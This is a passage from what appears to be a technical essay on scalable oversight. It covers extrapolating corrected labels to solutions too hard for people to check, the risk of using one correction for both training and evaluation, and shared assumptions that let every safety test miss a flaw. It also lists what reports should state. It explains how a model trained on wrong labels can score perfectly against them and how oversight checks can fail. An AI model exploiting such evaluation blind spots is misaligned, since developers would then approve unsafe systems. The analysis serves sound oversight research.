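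The ranges are valid only if answers with the same ratings are right equally often among labeled and unlabeled questions. Every combination of ratings that occurs among the unlabeled questions must also have some chance of occurring among the labeled ones. This second condition is positivity for ratings instead of questions, and it is much easier to satisfy. Five ratings with three levels each allow only 243 combinations, so a hard proof could easily have the same ratings as many easy ones.

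That doesn't make the extrapolation safer, because it now depends more on the other condition. Suppose the judge can't verify a solution and rates it 0.5 on every point. Perhaps 60% of checkable solutions with those ratings are right, but only 20% of the hard ones. That difference couldn't be detected from the trusted labels. The experiment doesn't test for it, since its unlabeled questions came from other subjects, not from problems too hard for people to check.

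We could avoid both conditions by giving every hard solution the full range from 0 to 1. All the midpoints would then be 0.5, every comparison would be zero, and the model would learn nothing, just as if we had dropped the solutions. But if we mixed full ranges with narrow ones, an answer we know nothing about would count as half right, so training would discourage it relative to one with a range of 0.7 to 1.

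In their smaller test, Lee and colleagues assign the full range to answers that are too unlike the labeled ones for the calculation to give a limit. But they also cap the weights that measure this difference to keep the calculation stable, which could produce a narrow range where the full range would better reflect the uncertainty.

### Training a model and vouching for it

Training on extrapolated labels is less risky than using them as evidence that a model is accurate or safe. A model that learned from bad labels may still fail a later check, but if the check relies on bad labels, people may approve the model and have no reason to look again. So a wrong label usually deserves a much larger penalty when we use it to certify a model than when we use it to train one.

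Using the same correction for training and evaluation is especially misleading. Suppose 10% of the corrected labels on hard solutions are wrong, and a model learns to reproduce them exactly. It would score 100% against those labels, although its true accuracy is 90%. A model that judged every solution correctly would score only 90%.

In *Combining weak-to-strong generalization with scalable oversight*, Leike suggests using one of the two methods for training and the other for evaluation. A developer could train a model on AI-assisted human judgments, then evaluate it with a separate reward model trained by weak-to-strong methods. Or the developer could train with the weak-to-strong reward model, then have people use an AI assistant to look for problems in the result.

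The strongest reason to use weak-to-strong training on work we can't check is that we can compare its results with another method's, and a disagreement is informative even if we trust neither. Suppose a debate judge and a weak-to-strong model disagree on 600 of the 3,000 hard solutions. One of them must be wrong each time, so at least one is wrong on 300 or more, an error rate of at least 10%. We also know to look at those 600 solutions first. Agreement on the other 2,400 is weaker evidence, because the two may share mistakes.

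A developer might prefer to avoid extrapolation and claim only what people have checked. This is possible in mathematics, because nobody has to use a proof that nobody can verify. It is harder to do when judging whether a new AI system is safe. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* points out that we can't put a system in a position to cause serious harm just to see whether it does. Developers have to rely on substitutes, such as honesty tests and experiments on weaker models, and then judge what the results imply about the real system. Anyone who deploys the system is relying on that extrapolation, even if they never state it.

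If an extrapolation isn't good enough, the developer can still delay deployment or limit what the system is allowed to do. The paper also warns that a safety assessment can be wrong even when each piece of evidence is correct, because the pieces share assumptions.

Suppose ten safety tests would each miss a serious flaw 20% of the time. If their errors were independent, all ten would miss it about once in ten million. But if all the tests rely on the same correction, and there is a 5% chance that it fails on hard cases and hides the flaw from every test, then the chance that they all miss it is at least 5%, however many we run.

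### What to report

Anyone who publishes a correction should give readers enough information to judge the extrapolation for themselves. Suppose we used Correction A on all 10,000 solutions, it was wrong on 5% of the checkable ones, and a wrong label costs nine times what a right one gains. The report should state:

- **The uncheckable share.** Experts could not judge 3,000 of the 10,000 solutions, or 30%. The report should also say who the experts were, and what time and tools they had.
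- **The worst-case range.** Between 66.5% and 96.5% of the corrected labels are right, and the trusted labels alone can't narrow this.
- **The assumption made.** The correction's error rate doesn't jump at difficulty 0.7, and it changes only slowly beyond that.
- **The value at which the conclusion fails.** Using the corrected labels for the hard solutions stops being worthwhile if their error rate there reaches 10%. A sudden rise of 5 points at the boundary would be enough, as would a steady rise of about 3.3 points for every 0.1 of difficulty.
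- **The largest difficulty gap tested.** With trusted labels only up to 0.4, the error rate stayed at 5% as far as 0.7, a distance of 0.3. Nobody has scored the correction on any solution harder than 0.7.
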